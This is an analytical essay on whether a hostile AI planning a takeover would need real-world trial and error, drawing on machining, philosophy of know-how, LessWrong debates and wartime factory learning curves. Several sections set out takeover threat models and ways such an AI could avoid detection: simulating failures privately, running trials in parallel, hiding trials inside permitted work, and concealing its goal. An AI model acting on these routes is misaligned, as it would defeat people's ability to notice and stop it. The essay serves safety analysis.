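# Learning by Doing as a Time Cost and a Detection Risk for a Hostile AI

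## The argument and the terms it uses

Learning by doing is improvement that comes from carrying out an activity and correcting what goes wrong. Economists use the idea to explain why a factory builds its thousandth aeroplane with far less labour than its first. It also comes up in AI safety, in discussions of a hypothetical AI system that sets out to take power from people. Such a system would have to make many things work in the real world, which people usually learn to do by trying, failing and trying again. If an AI had to learn the same way, its preparations would take time, and some of its failures might alert people while they could still stop it.

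The claim that needing to practice would delay a hostile AI is separate from the claim that its practice could warn people. Both depend on how much the AI could know without practice, so it helps to look first at what practice teaches in a case unrelated to taking power.

### What a machining plan leaves out

*Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (Adam Karvonen, April 2025) describes a test that Karvonen had been giving to language models for two years. Karvonen is an AI researcher who had earlier machined prototype parts for rocket engines. He showed each model a small brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a computer-controlled lathe, which spins the workpiece against a cutter, and a mill, which moves a spinning cutter over a clamped workpiece. He thought most machinists in a small workshop would find the job routine, but every model failed at it. Newer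 models have since replaced the ones he tested, but his explanation of what a good plan has to allow for is still useful.

The part is a rod 3/16 of an inch thick and more than ten times as long. A rod that slender bends away from the cutter or vibrates against it (chatter), and either one ruins the surface and the dimensions. Textbooks recommend taking several light passes and supporting the free end with a tailstock, but the tailstock's pressure can bow soft brass this thin. Karvonen would start with a bar four times as thick as the finished rod and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, so that the uncut metal holds the rod stiff. Machinists learn this technique from mentors, and it contradicts the usual guidelines.

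The clamp that holds the rod for the first few holes also covers the place where a later hole has to go, and rotating the clamp does not uncover it. A spot drill is a short drill that starts a hole so that the next drill does not wander. Karvonen knows from having made the mistake himself that a spot drill in the usual sizes would probably hit a nearby shoulder of the part before it centred the hole.

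These things aren't secret, but according to Karvonen, writing them all down isn't worth the effort when a mentor can show a beginner at the machine. Machining leaves a finished part, but no record like the code and change history that programmers produce as they work.

Some of a machinist's job has proved easy to automate. *MillBill* (2026) describes an AI agent that plans milling jobs and leaves the geometry to conventional algorithms. On 100 simulated parts, the agent left 97.4% of the surface within a tenth of a millimetre of the design. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that wrote its own geometry code reached 94.3%, and a standard-practice plan made without a language model reached 97.0%. But the simulation leaves out clamping, vibration, tool wear and tool bending, so a program that passes may still fail on a real machine. Karvonen found nearly the same things missing from the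 written plans.

### Know-how, tacit knowledge and learning by doing

Practical knowledge, or know-how, is the ability to make something work in real conditions, as opposed to knowing facts about it. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle popularized the distinction between "knowing how" and "knowing that" in 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates it with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The beginner now knows a fact about how to swim but might still be unable to do it. In Ryle's words, "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", and inculcation is gradual.

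Some later philosophers, the intellectualists, disagree with Ryle and hold that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. On their view, knowing how to swim means knowing that a certain way of moving is a way to swim. They still have to explain why the beginner drowns, and many do so by adding that one must grasp this fact in a practical way, which watching does not provide. It matters little here who is right, because on either view the instructor's sentence was not enough.

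One intellectualist proposal that does help is Carlotta Pavese's, which compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program that breaks the task into steps the system can already execute. On this view, whether a written instruction is enough depends on what the reader can already do. For example, "Start with a thick bar and take one deep pass" is enough for a machinist but of little use to someone who has never set up a lathe.

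Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders cannot fully put into words. The term goes back to *The Tacit Dimension*, in which the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Much unwritten know-how is not tacit in this sense. Karvonen, for example, explained the deep pass in a few sentences once he had a reason to, and it is now on record. An AI that lacked such a trick could ask a machinist. It could not get tacit knowledge that way, but it might get some from its training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that further training lets a model predict people's preferences beyond what the model can express. The same paper predicts that gaps in tacit knowledge will hold AI back on the hardest tasks.

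Kenneth Arrow introduced "learning by doing" as a term in economics in a 1962 paper. He wanted to explain technological progress, which the growth models of the time assumed would happen as years passed. Geanakoplos writes in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn from solving new problems, not from repeating old ones. Arrow also drew on an aircraft engineer's finding that labour per airframe falls predictably as output grows, an early example of what is now called a learning curve. Joseph Stiglitz, who co-wrote a book that builds on Arrow's idea, says in Columbia Business School's *how learning creates growth* that "you can't make steel by reading a book."

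*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes two sources of tacit skill: doing the work and working alongside someone more experienced. It treats solitary trial and error as an inefficient substitute for a mentor. An AI with human teachers, willing or unwitting, might therefore need fewer trials of its own, where a trial is one real-world attempt whose result teaches the learner something.

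### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose aims conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment by behaviour, as a propensity to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. This definition includes mild cases such as the report's example of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack him, which nobody had intended and which did not threaten anyone's hold on power.

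The argument about learning by doing concerns a more worrying kind of system, an AI that pursues some goal of its own and expects people to interfere. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) explains that such an AI has an incentive to hide its goal until people can no longer interfere. Such an AI would also try to hide its practice. A misaligned AI is not necessarily out of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that sufficient safety measures might keep control of a system with the wrong aims.

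Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains power that people cannot take back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the usual route, in which AIs that can together outthink humanity, and whose goals conflict with human interests, may prefer a world they fully control and so disempower the people trying to control them. "Loss of control" is a broader term. Bengio and colleagues apply it when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people could lose control through disruption caused by AI, even if no AI gains control.

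Uuk and colleagues also cite a scale with three degrees of loss of control. In a deviation, the harm is small and people can easily interrupt it. In a bounded loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still end it. In a strict loss of control, which includes takeover, the harm is severe and people cannot end it. AI safety researchers use the term "warning shot" for a harmful or alarming AI failure that people notice and that falls short of takeover.

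Experts disagree about how likely it is that a misaligned AI will plan a takeover. The argument below assumes that such an AI exists and concerns the practice it would need to carry out its plan.

### The five premises

1. The plan needs know-how that is not on record.
2. The AI can gain this know-how only through trials.
3. Trials take calendar time.
4. Some trials fail where people can see.
5. People recognise these failures for what they are, and can act on them before it is too late.

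The first three together give a time cost. If a plan depends on know-how that only trials can supply, and the trials take weeks, the AI cannot finish before the trials do. (If it has to wait longer for something else anyway, such as the building of a factory, the trials may add nothing to the total.) Karvonen's early years in manufacturing are a small example. He did thousands of dollars' worth of damage while he was learning and lost tens of thousands in revenue because he was slow. Some mistakes also take far longer to notice than a scrapped part. He mentions rot that appears years after someone applied waterproofing badly.

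The detection risk is useful only if all five premises hold. Without the first two, there would be no trials to notice. Without the third, the AI could fail, correct itself and succeed in one afternoon, so the warning would come too late to use. The fourth provides visible evidence. In a machine shop, this premise is often easily met, because a bad collision between tool and workpiece can require major repairs.

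The fifth premise requires people to do more than notice a mistake. A foreman who finds a scrapped part can tell that somebody made a mistake, but not what the part was for. Even if he guesses correctly, he still needs the authority and time to act. The intervention window runs from when people recognise a hostile effort to when they can no longer stop it.

Sources disagree on this last step. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases, so that people who detect it early can intervene in time. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts also expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. But Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases people may be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

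Some made-up numbers show how far apart the time cost and the detection risk can come. Suppose the plan takes 50 trials of one week each, and each trial has a 1% chance, independent of the others, of failing in a way that people notice and understand. One after another, the trials take about a year. The chance that people catch at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.40.$$

If the AI runs ten trials at a time, the trials take five weeks instead of a year. The chance of detection stays at 40%, but people have much less time to respond. If the AI instead finds a way to fail only in private, the chance of detection drops to zero and the trials still take a year. Real failures would not be independent, because one alarming incident makes people look harder for the next.

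### Ways out, and the evidence on each premise

An AI might get around the argument in several ways. Better inference would let it learn more from existing records and from each trial, and Karvonen himself thinks that automated AI researchers might invent much more sample-efficient algorithms, which need less experience to reach a given level of skill. Simulation, a form of learning before doing, would move many of the failures inside a computer, where they would use few resources and outsiders wouldn't see them. Running many trials at once would save calendar time, as in the example above. Trials hidden inside permitted work would look like ordinary business, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that AI companies may well hand parts of their research to a misaligned agent with permissions like an employee's. The AI could also choose a plan that needs little new know-how. *Superintelligence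 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises one such possibility, seeking bargaining leverage by digital means.

That last way out directly challenges the first premise. Bengio and colleagues list capabilities relevant to loss of control, and they call the list non-exhaustive. It includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication, but no physical craft. Persuasion is also a practical skill, but the written record of it is much richer than the record of how to hold a thin brass rod.

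Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. The second premise, that reasoning can't fully replace trials, is partly a matter of principle, and in 2022 writers on AI risk argued over whether an AI could take over with no trial and error at all. Engineering case studies test the first two premises together, because they let us check whether anyone could have used existing knowledge to foresee a failure that surprised the designers. Factory records bear on the third premise because they show how long production know-how takes to build up, though only in human organisations. For comparison, experiments on AI systems that learn by trial and error show how many attempts a machine needs.

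The closest precedents for the fourth premise are secret weapons programmes, whose staff had to learn by doing while foreign intelligence services looked for signs of the work. Those histories are also relevant to the fifth premise, as is the record of AI systems already in use, which have failed publicly often enough to show how people respond. Modelling or forecasting a takeover attempt requires putting a number on every premise at once.

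## Arguments from principle: can reasoning replace trial and error?

The second premise is that an AI can gain the missing know-how only through trials. People who reject it argue that humans need many attempts because they learn little from each, and that a much better reasoner would need few. People who accept it answer that thinking can't supply facts nobody has observed. Most of them made their case on blogs and on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. They had no superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) to test, so they relied on thought experiments, history and physics.

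### What a reasoner can get from little data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of an AI takeover, used a story, *That Alien Message* (2008), to argue that few trials can be enough. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, and each change sends one binary digit (bit). The flickering stops after about four million bits and starts again ten years later. Each burst turns out to be one frame of a film of another universe. With a decade to think about each frame, physicists guess the geometry of that universe from the first and write equations of motion after the second. They correct the equations after the third, and the fifth frame looks almost exactly as they expect.

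The people in the story turn out to stand for an AI, and the slow, dim senders of the message stand for us. The people learn to manipulate the senders and gain a foothold in their world. This takes three days from the first conversation, by the senders' clock. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He thinks a superintelligence using a webcam to watch an apple fall would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame.

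Even in the story, reasoning does not replace experiments altogether. Before they act, the people read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the senders' experiments than the senders did, but somebody still had to run those experiments. A real AI would likewise have every result in the human record, but not the tricks that Karvonen's machinists never wrote down.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to inference. One bit of new evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Suppose a machine fails and an AI lists 1,000 equally likely causes. If it can run tests that each answer yes or no to "is the cause in this half of the list?", the first test leaves 500 causes, the second 250, and so on. Ten tests are enough, because

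$$2^{10} = 1024 > 1000.$$

Checking one cause at a time would take about 500 tests on average. If each test takes a week, good inference cuts the time from nearly ten years to ten weeks. The AI can even finish in one week if it numbers the causes in binary and uses each test to check one of the ten digits. No test depends on another's result, so all ten can run at once.

Real tests rarely split the possible causes evenly. Replacing one part of the machine, for example, only separates one cause from the other 999. Errors also increase the number of tests needed. If each test gives a wrong answer one time in ten, it provides only about half a bit of information, and the AI needs at least about 19 tests.

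A worse problem arises if the true cause is not on the list. The ten tests will still usually point to a listed cause, but it will be the wrong one. The AI finds this out when it fixes that cause and the machine fails again, which is ordinary trial and error. Further tests could rule out all 1,000 causes, but however many the AI ran, they would not identify the real one. Adding "something else" as entry 1,001 wouldn't tell the AI what to repair.

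Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner avoids this problem because its list of hypotheses is complete. It uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives more weight to shorter programs. The method requires infinite computing power, so any actual AI has to work from a shorter list. I think the two sides mainly disagree about how good that list would be.

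*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (April 2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, considers what a video of a real falling apple could reveal. The first few frames might show that the apple is solid and accelerates, but after 2,000 frames, another one adds almost nothing. The video also can't show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a purpose-built balance and an enclosure that kept out the wind.

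A commenter defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that general relativity and Newton's theory predict nearly the same motion for a falling object. General relativity might also be about as simple as Newton's theory when written from first principles, so a superintelligence could reasonably keep both as candidates. That may be right, and it is all that Yudkowsky strictly claimed. But an AI that wants to build something needs to know which theory is true, and to find out it needs an observation for which the two predict different results. titotal concedes that a real AI would have far more evidence than a few images.

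### A takeover without practice

Yudkowsky applied the idea to takeover in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022). The essay lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general ability at or above the human level, will kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI uses the internet to get people to do small physical jobs without knowing their purpose. It ends up with technology that no longer depends on people, then strikes everywhere at once, before anyone knows there is a conflict. He presents this as the minimum a superintelligence could do, and expects an actual attack to be at least as bad.

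Yudkowsky's scenario contains no failed attempts, and he suggests why in the same essay when he writes that nobody gets 1,000 failed tries at an act on this scale, because people will notice. He is talking about developers who might use an AI for a drastic protective act, but the remark applies equally to a hostile AI. So he more or less accepts the fourth premise, that failures would be visible. He rejects the second, because he expects a sufficiently capable system to carry skills over from tasks it can easily practise to one it can't.

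His evidence that machines can move beyond human experience is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero shows that an AI can learn without human teachers, but it still learned by trial and error, playing millions of games and losing many of them. It could do this quickly and privately because the rules of Go are short and completely known, so a computer can reproduce the game exactly. An AI that wanted to practise chemistry or persuasion the same way would need an equally accurate simulation.

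### Thinkism, and failure as a condition of skill

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it. The answer isn't in the literature, and the experiments needed to find it take calendar time because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

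Kelly's examples work well against the idea that a superintelligence would solve our great problems overnight, but they are less useful for judging a takeover. Ageing and particle physics are hard partly because the missing facts are so remote from anything people have measured, and an AI seeking power could choose a plan that doesn't depend on such facts. Kelly also agrees that AI would speed up discovery considerably. His argument supports some delay but doesn't establish how long it would be.

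The writer juggins argued more generally in January 2025 that acquiring a new skill requires failure and that there is always a harder task left to fail at. If so, a more capable AI would still fail, but at harder tasks, much as experienced climbers still fall on harder routes.

I find the first half of this more convincing than the second. There may always be something an AI can't do, but it needs to succeed at only one takeover, and we can't tell from the general rule whether its existing skills are enough for that. People can make a takeover harder by defending themselves, which strengthens the argument. But AlphaZero's record shows that an AI can fail where nobody is watching, so even a skill that requires failure might not produce a warning.

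### Simulation as a substitute for trials

Simulation is the most obvious way for a hostile AI to fail without being seen. Kelly objects that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out. Someone then has to check that the omission doesn't matter, and that check can go only as fast as the real thing. With the 1,000 causes, for instance, a simulation can search the list very quickly, but it contains only the causes that somebody put in.

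A LessWrong user called anonymousaisafety gave a more technical version in the comments on Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY: Can AGI destroy us without trial & error?* (June 2022). Engineers simulate a continuous process in small time steps. Smaller steps give a more accurate answer but take longer to compute, and some problems are hard to divide among many computers. Electronics engineers therefore use quick, rough simulations for daily work, run slow ones on the critical parts, and still sometimes find that the manufactured board doesn't work. An AI tool from the chip designer Nvidia cut one calculation from three hours to three seconds at 94% accuracy. That helps greatly with daily work, but anonymousaisafety would still want the slow simulation before sending a design to a factory that takes months to deliver.

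The same user argued that many planning and design problems belong to classes whose exact solutions take impractically long to compute, however clever the solver. Other commenters made the good point that these limits describe the worst case, which a designer can avoid by choosing parts whose behaviour is easy to predict. If the strength of a part varies by 5% for complicated reasons, the designer can allow a 10% margin and ignore the reasons. If a mechanism is chaotic, so that tiny disturbances grow until nobody can predict the result, the designer can leave it out or correct it as it runs.

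Human engineers do this all the time, which greatly weakens the claim that an AI would have to simulate the world exactly. A person in the discussion who simulates materials for a living added that approximate methods work quite well for many purposes. But a margin of 10% covers only the variation that the designer knows about, and Karvonen's slender brass rod shows how a standard precaution (the tailstock) can itself cause the trouble. A designer can choose its parts but not its surroundings, which in a takeover include people who react. There may also be no combination of predictable parts that does what the AI wants.

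Both sides cited AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky argued that it showed an ordinary AI could solve a problem people had thought might be too hard even for a superintelligence. Sokolsky replied that AlphaFold at the time could not handle groups of proteins or the other molecules that bind to them, and predicted that filling such gaps would take decades of laboratory work. AlphaFold 3 began predicting both kinds of structure in 2024. Biologists still check important predictions in the laboratory, but this gap narrowed quickly enough that it is risky to assume any particular gap in simulation will last for decades.

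### Where the figure of 30 years comes from

In a post written a week after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Sokolsky agreed that AGI would eventually be dangerous but disputed how quickly it would become so. He wrote that Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed an AI could carry out its plan without the trial and error that human inventors need. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in only 143 days, but its engineers had decades of earlier aircraft to learn from. Sokolsky therefore looked for technologies that had started with little earlier work to learn from.

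| Technology | What Sokolsky counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Start of the Wright brothers' work to mass manufacture | 27 |
| Submarine | Working prototype to one that could sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis to mass manufacture | 36 |
| LED | Experimental device to useful commercial lighting | At least 30 |
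| Digital photography | Development until it overtook film on cost and quality | About 30 |

Sokolsky granted that an AI would think faster than people, never sleep and coordinate better. But it would run on stationary computers and depend on human hands for its experiments, so he expected it to take at least 30 years "no matter how smart the AI will be". It would also need to replace the people who keep its hardware running. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, railways and factories in several countries. Hacking a factory would not be enough, since even highly automated ones make a fixed set of products and need people to load and adjust the machines and finish the products. A new chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to pass through an existing production line. He therefore predicted that a hostile AI would spend decades persuading people to let it run supply chains and experiments, and attack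 only when it no longer needed them.

Several commenters answered that the intervals in the table measure many things besides trial and error. For long periods, few people were trying to improve submarines. Another commenter noted that roughly 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, which cuts the 27 years for aeroplanes to about 15. The atomic bomb is an even clearer case, because Einstein was not trying to build one in 1905 and physicists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938, less than seven years before Hiroshima. For mRNA vaccines, a commenter asked how much of the delay came between having the idea and finding a use for it.

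Mass manufacture is also the wrong threshold for some purposes. A hostile AI might need only a few specialised devices, and they wouldn't have to be cheap enough to sell. Making a handful of pencils by hand takes far less than mass-producing them. This argument applies better to an attack than to its aftermath, because an AI that destroyed the economy would still need electricity and replacement chips, which a few devices don't provide. One commenter thought a misaligned AI might take the risk anyway if people would otherwise shut it down. But takeover doesn't require getting rid of people. An AI that held power over them could keep them working in the factories, so 30 years might be a fair estimate for full independence but far too long for takeover.

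Human cooperation could also shorten the work. A commenter who agreed that an AGI would need lots of trial and error expected it to be much faster than human researchers if people helped, and slower if it had to keep its work secret. Cooperation could lower the detection risk too. In Sokolsky's own forecast, people let the AI run its experiments because they expect to benefit. Its failures would be visible but would look like the normal setbacks of a research project, so the fifth premise would fail even though the fourth held.

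Someone else observed that people who discover something by trial and error often see afterwards how they could have reasoned it out. This is nearly always true of software failures. But programmers still can't build large systems without testing them, so the observation shows only that a better reasoner could avoid some failures. Engineering case studies can help to show how many.

I don't think the 30-year figure holds up against these replies. Without the idle periods and the spread to mass markets, the two best-documented entries shrink to about 15 years and less than seven. Even these are times for human teams, which spent part of them thinking. Sokolsky's conclusion requires that better thinking could save none of the remaining time, and he gives no evidence for that. Still, none of these technologies went from a first idea to a working device without years of building and testing.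 The commenter who made the opposite forecast, doubting that people would have more than a year after the release of a capable AGI, gave no calculation either.

### Amodei on what intelligence cannot speed up

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mainly about the good that AI could do. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in days and the idea that they would add very little.

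Economists define the marginal return to labour or capital as what one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence in the same way and asking what limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. The first limit he lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware operate at their own speeds, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also be lacking, as in particle physics. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster predict them only slightly further ahead. The other two limits are physical law and the constraints that people impose, such as rules on clinical trials.

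For biology, he guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments and hardware need an "irreducible" number of repetitions to learn what can't be worked out by logic. Within that limit, he expects AI to run many experiments in parallel and to choose them better, as in the example of the 1,000 causes. Over longer periods, it could also invent methods that replace slow experiments with quick ones.

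A simple formula makes it easier to compare the positions. If a fraction $w$ of a project's time consists of waiting for the physical world, and thinking becomes instantaneous, the project speeds up by at most

$$\frac{1}{w}.$$

Sokolsky's "no matter how smart" amounts to $w = 1$, where better thinking saves no time. Yudkowsky's scenario requires $w$ to be close to zero. A tenfold speed-up, like the one Amodei expects in biology, would require a $w$ of 10% or less and turn 30 years into three and seven years into about eight months. These figures are only illustrative, because Amodei's guess describes a whole field, where many independent projects can run side by side. A single project whose steps depend on each other might speed up much less. But better experiments could also reduce $w$.

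Amodei's guess also assumes that the AI obeys the law. A misaligned AI could ignore the rules on clinical trials, as Amodei briefly acknowledges. But it would have to work in secret unless people were helping it, and nobody in this debate has estimated how much secrecy would slow it down.

Amodei's later statements still acknowledge the limits but don't treat them as much protection. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he calls AIs' lack of bodies the best possible counterargument to the fear that they could take over the world, but responds that they could take control of existing robots, speed up robotics research, and manipulate or pay people to act for them. He also doubts that they would need a physical presence, since people already do much of their work for others they have never met.

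In early 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, to expect a world in which things are "extremely fast, but not instant". Even if an AI could invent a cure for every disease, he said, someone would have to make the drugs and get them approved, and he recalled that the COVID vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone. Patel suggested that AI had advanced quickly in programming because the code records much of what a programmer needs to know, an advantage that other kinds of work lack. Amodei replied that a model can learn at once, by reading the code, what a new employee might need six months to learn. Karvonen drew a similar contrast between programming and machining. If that contrast holds, AI could skip the apprenticeship in software long before it could do so in a workshop.

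Amodei still held to the faster end of his forecast later in 2026, when Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* reported his view that it could. By September he was also arguing for slower AI development. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported his belief that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. By that standard, a hostile AI that needed a year or two of trials would give people valuable time. But Amodei was describing time that people know they have and spend on safety research, and people would not know about this delay if the AI hid its trials well.

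## Factory records: how quickly production know-how builds up

Yudkowsky, Sokolsky and Amodei could only guess how long an AI's trials would take. There are better figures for people, because manufacturers have kept records for about a century. These show how many hours of labour went into successive aeroplanes and ships and, in one plant, how many mistakes workers made on each car. The records are mainly relevant to the third premise, that trials take calendar time. They also show where know-how ends up, which matters for a learner that can copy itself.

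### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aeroplanes against their place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the points lay close to a straight line. Economists call the pattern Wright's law:

$$C_n = C_1 \, n^{-b}$$

Here $C_1$ is the cost of the first unit, $C_n$ is the cost of unit number $n$, and $b$ sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling $n$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. The learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time total output doubles, is therefore $1 - 2^{-b}$. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, writes that Wright's estimates led engineers to accept 20% as the usual figure for aircraft. That makes $b$ about 0.322, and so

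$$100^{-0.322} \approx 0.23 \qquad 1000^{-0.322} \approx 0.11.$$

The hundredth aeroplane costs about 23% as much as the first, and the thousandth about 11%. The cost roughly halves over the first ten units, again over the next 90, and again over the next 900.

The formula does not include time. A factory that makes ten units a month reaches its thousandth after more than eight years, while one that makes 100 a month gets there in ten months. If the law holds at both speeds, an AI could shorten its learning by building faster, or by building in many places and pooling the results. There is a limit, because units under construction at the same time can't benefit from each other's mistakes. The AI would also still have to build 1,000 units, which takes materials and floor space.

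### A car plant's first year with a new model

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (2012), Levitt, List and Syverson followed nearly 200,000 cars through one assembly plant over a model year. The company had just redesigned the car, rearranged the line and organised the workers into teams. The plant's software tracked several hundred operations on each car and recorded anything that went wrong.

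At the start, in mid-August, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had roughly 20 (the paper's introduction reports a fall of more than 80%), and by the end of the year about 10. Total output grew a hundredfold in those eight weeks. Levitt and colleagues' fitted curve has an exponent of about 0.3, which means that defects per car halve with each tenfold rise in total output. A hundredfold rise would therefore cut defects from 70 to 17.5 per car, close to the recorded figure of roughly 20.

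They also checked whether quality improved with time alone. Once they had allowed for the number of cars built, quality was slightly worse in later weeks, if anything, which supports the idea that learning depends on the number of units built rather than on time. But the managers chose how fast to run the line, and they may well have run it slowly while there was a lot to fix. Some of the learning also depended on when managers visited. Workers wrote problems on their team's whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came to deal with the ones worth fixing. A line running ten times as fast would have built many more cars with the same faults between visits. An AI could read every complaint as it arrived, but somebody would still have to adjust the workstation.

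The worst fifth of the workstations accounted for more than 80% of the defects. About half of the stations in that group early on were still in it at the end of the year, even though defects this concentrated look like an easy target for a good diagnostician. The plant's own software showed where the problems were, so finding them can't have been the only difficulty.

Seven weeks after production began, the company added a second shift, whose workers had spent one week watching the first shift at their stations. From the beginning they made fewer mistakes than the first shift was making at the time, and over the year their defect rate was 5–10% lower. So they didn't have to repeat two months of learning. Training alone wouldn't explain why they did better than the workers they had watched, even if the first shift passed on everything it knew in that week. Levitt and colleagues conclude that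 much of the know-how was in the plant itself, in adjusted tools, redesigned workstations and the way managers organised the work. This fits with their finding that absences among experienced workers made little difference.

New variants of the car started with higher defect rates than existing ones, even though the workers and plant were the same and the cars shared a platform. When the second variant arrived, 17 weeks after the first, its defect rate was well above the first variant's rate at the time and took four weeks to fall to that level. The third variant never caught up. It averaged about 16 defects per car in the last 12 weeks of the year, compared with about 8 for each of the others. Its introduction also raised defects on the first variant by almost 30% for a few weeks.

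An AI can copy everything it has learned into another instance of itself, which then doesn't have to relearn it. The second shift shows that people can come close to this when they start work in a plant whose problems others have already fixed. Copying would have helped much less with the third variant, because nobody yet had the missing know-how. A takeover plan that nobody has tried before would have the same problem.

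### Moving know-how to another factory

Building the same product somewhere else is a harder test of copying. During the Second World War the US government had several companies build the same bombers, and Johnstone (2023), in *Second Source Manufacturing*, measured how much know-how reached each new plant. He compares the labour in the new plant's first aircraft with the savings the original plant had made by then. The loss of learning is zero if the new plant starts with all of those savings and 100% if it starts where the original plant started.

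| Bomber | New plant | Company | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 | Burbank | Vega | 2% |
| B-17 | Long Beach | Douglas | 12% |
| B-24 | Fort Worth | Consolidated (the original maker) | 3% |
| B-24 | Tulsa | Douglas | 47% |
| B-24 | Dallas | North American | 54% |
| B-24 | Willow Run | Ford | 106% |
| B-29 | Renton | Boeing (the original maker) | 14% |
| B-29 | Omaha | Martin | 36% |
| B-29 | Marietta | Bell | 49% |

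A new plant loses 36% of the learning on average. Even a small loss sets it back many units, because the last reductions in hours take so many units to achieve. In Johnstone's worked example, the original plant has built 150 aircraft at a 20% learning rate, and the 150th took just under 4,000 hours. A new plant that loses 20% of the learning needs about 7,200 hours for its first aircraft, as many as the original plant needed for its 24th. By the same arithmetic, a new plant with the average loss would need about as many hours for its first aircraft as the original plant needed for its ninth.

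Ford's first B-24 took more labour than the first one built by Consolidated, the original maker. Ford had rejected Consolidated's methods in favour of a car-style assembly line. It built 21,000 jigs and fixtures (devices that hold parts in position) but used only 11,000. It also had to redo 30,000 drawings, because the part drawings didn't match the full-size patterns. Consolidated had never corrected the drawings, since its skilled workers sorted out the differences on the shop floor. Like Karvonen's machining tricks, these corrections weren't secret, but nobody had written them down. Ford did eventually build the B-24 more cheaply than any other plant.

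Fort Worth and Renton did much better, and each opened with managers and engineers from its company's existing plants. An AI could send a copy of itself to a new site without taking anyone away from the first. But the copy would know only what the original had learned. If the original had seen Consolidated's drawings but never watched the workers, the copy would have arrived in Michigan with the same 30,000 faulty drawings. Careful cooperation also helped. The three B-17 companies shared improvements with each other through a joint committee, and their new plants lost very little.

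Better technology doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Johnstone found an average loss of 37% in six cases from the past 30 years, even though the original maker had tried hard to pass on its methods each time. Most of the details of these cases are confidential.

### How much of the saving comes from experience

A falling cost curve doesn't prove that experience lowered the cost. Customers buy more of a product when its price drops, so lower costs can also cause higher output. And when output grows by a steady percentage each year, the logarithm of cumulative output rises almost linearly with time. Nobody can then tell whether costs fell because people had built more or because time had passed.

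Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used US military production in the Second World War to get around both problems. Military needs drove demand regardless of price, and output rose, levelled off and then fell. At Ford, for example, monthly output of one armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the next spring, while the labour needed for each car kept falling. That suggests accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

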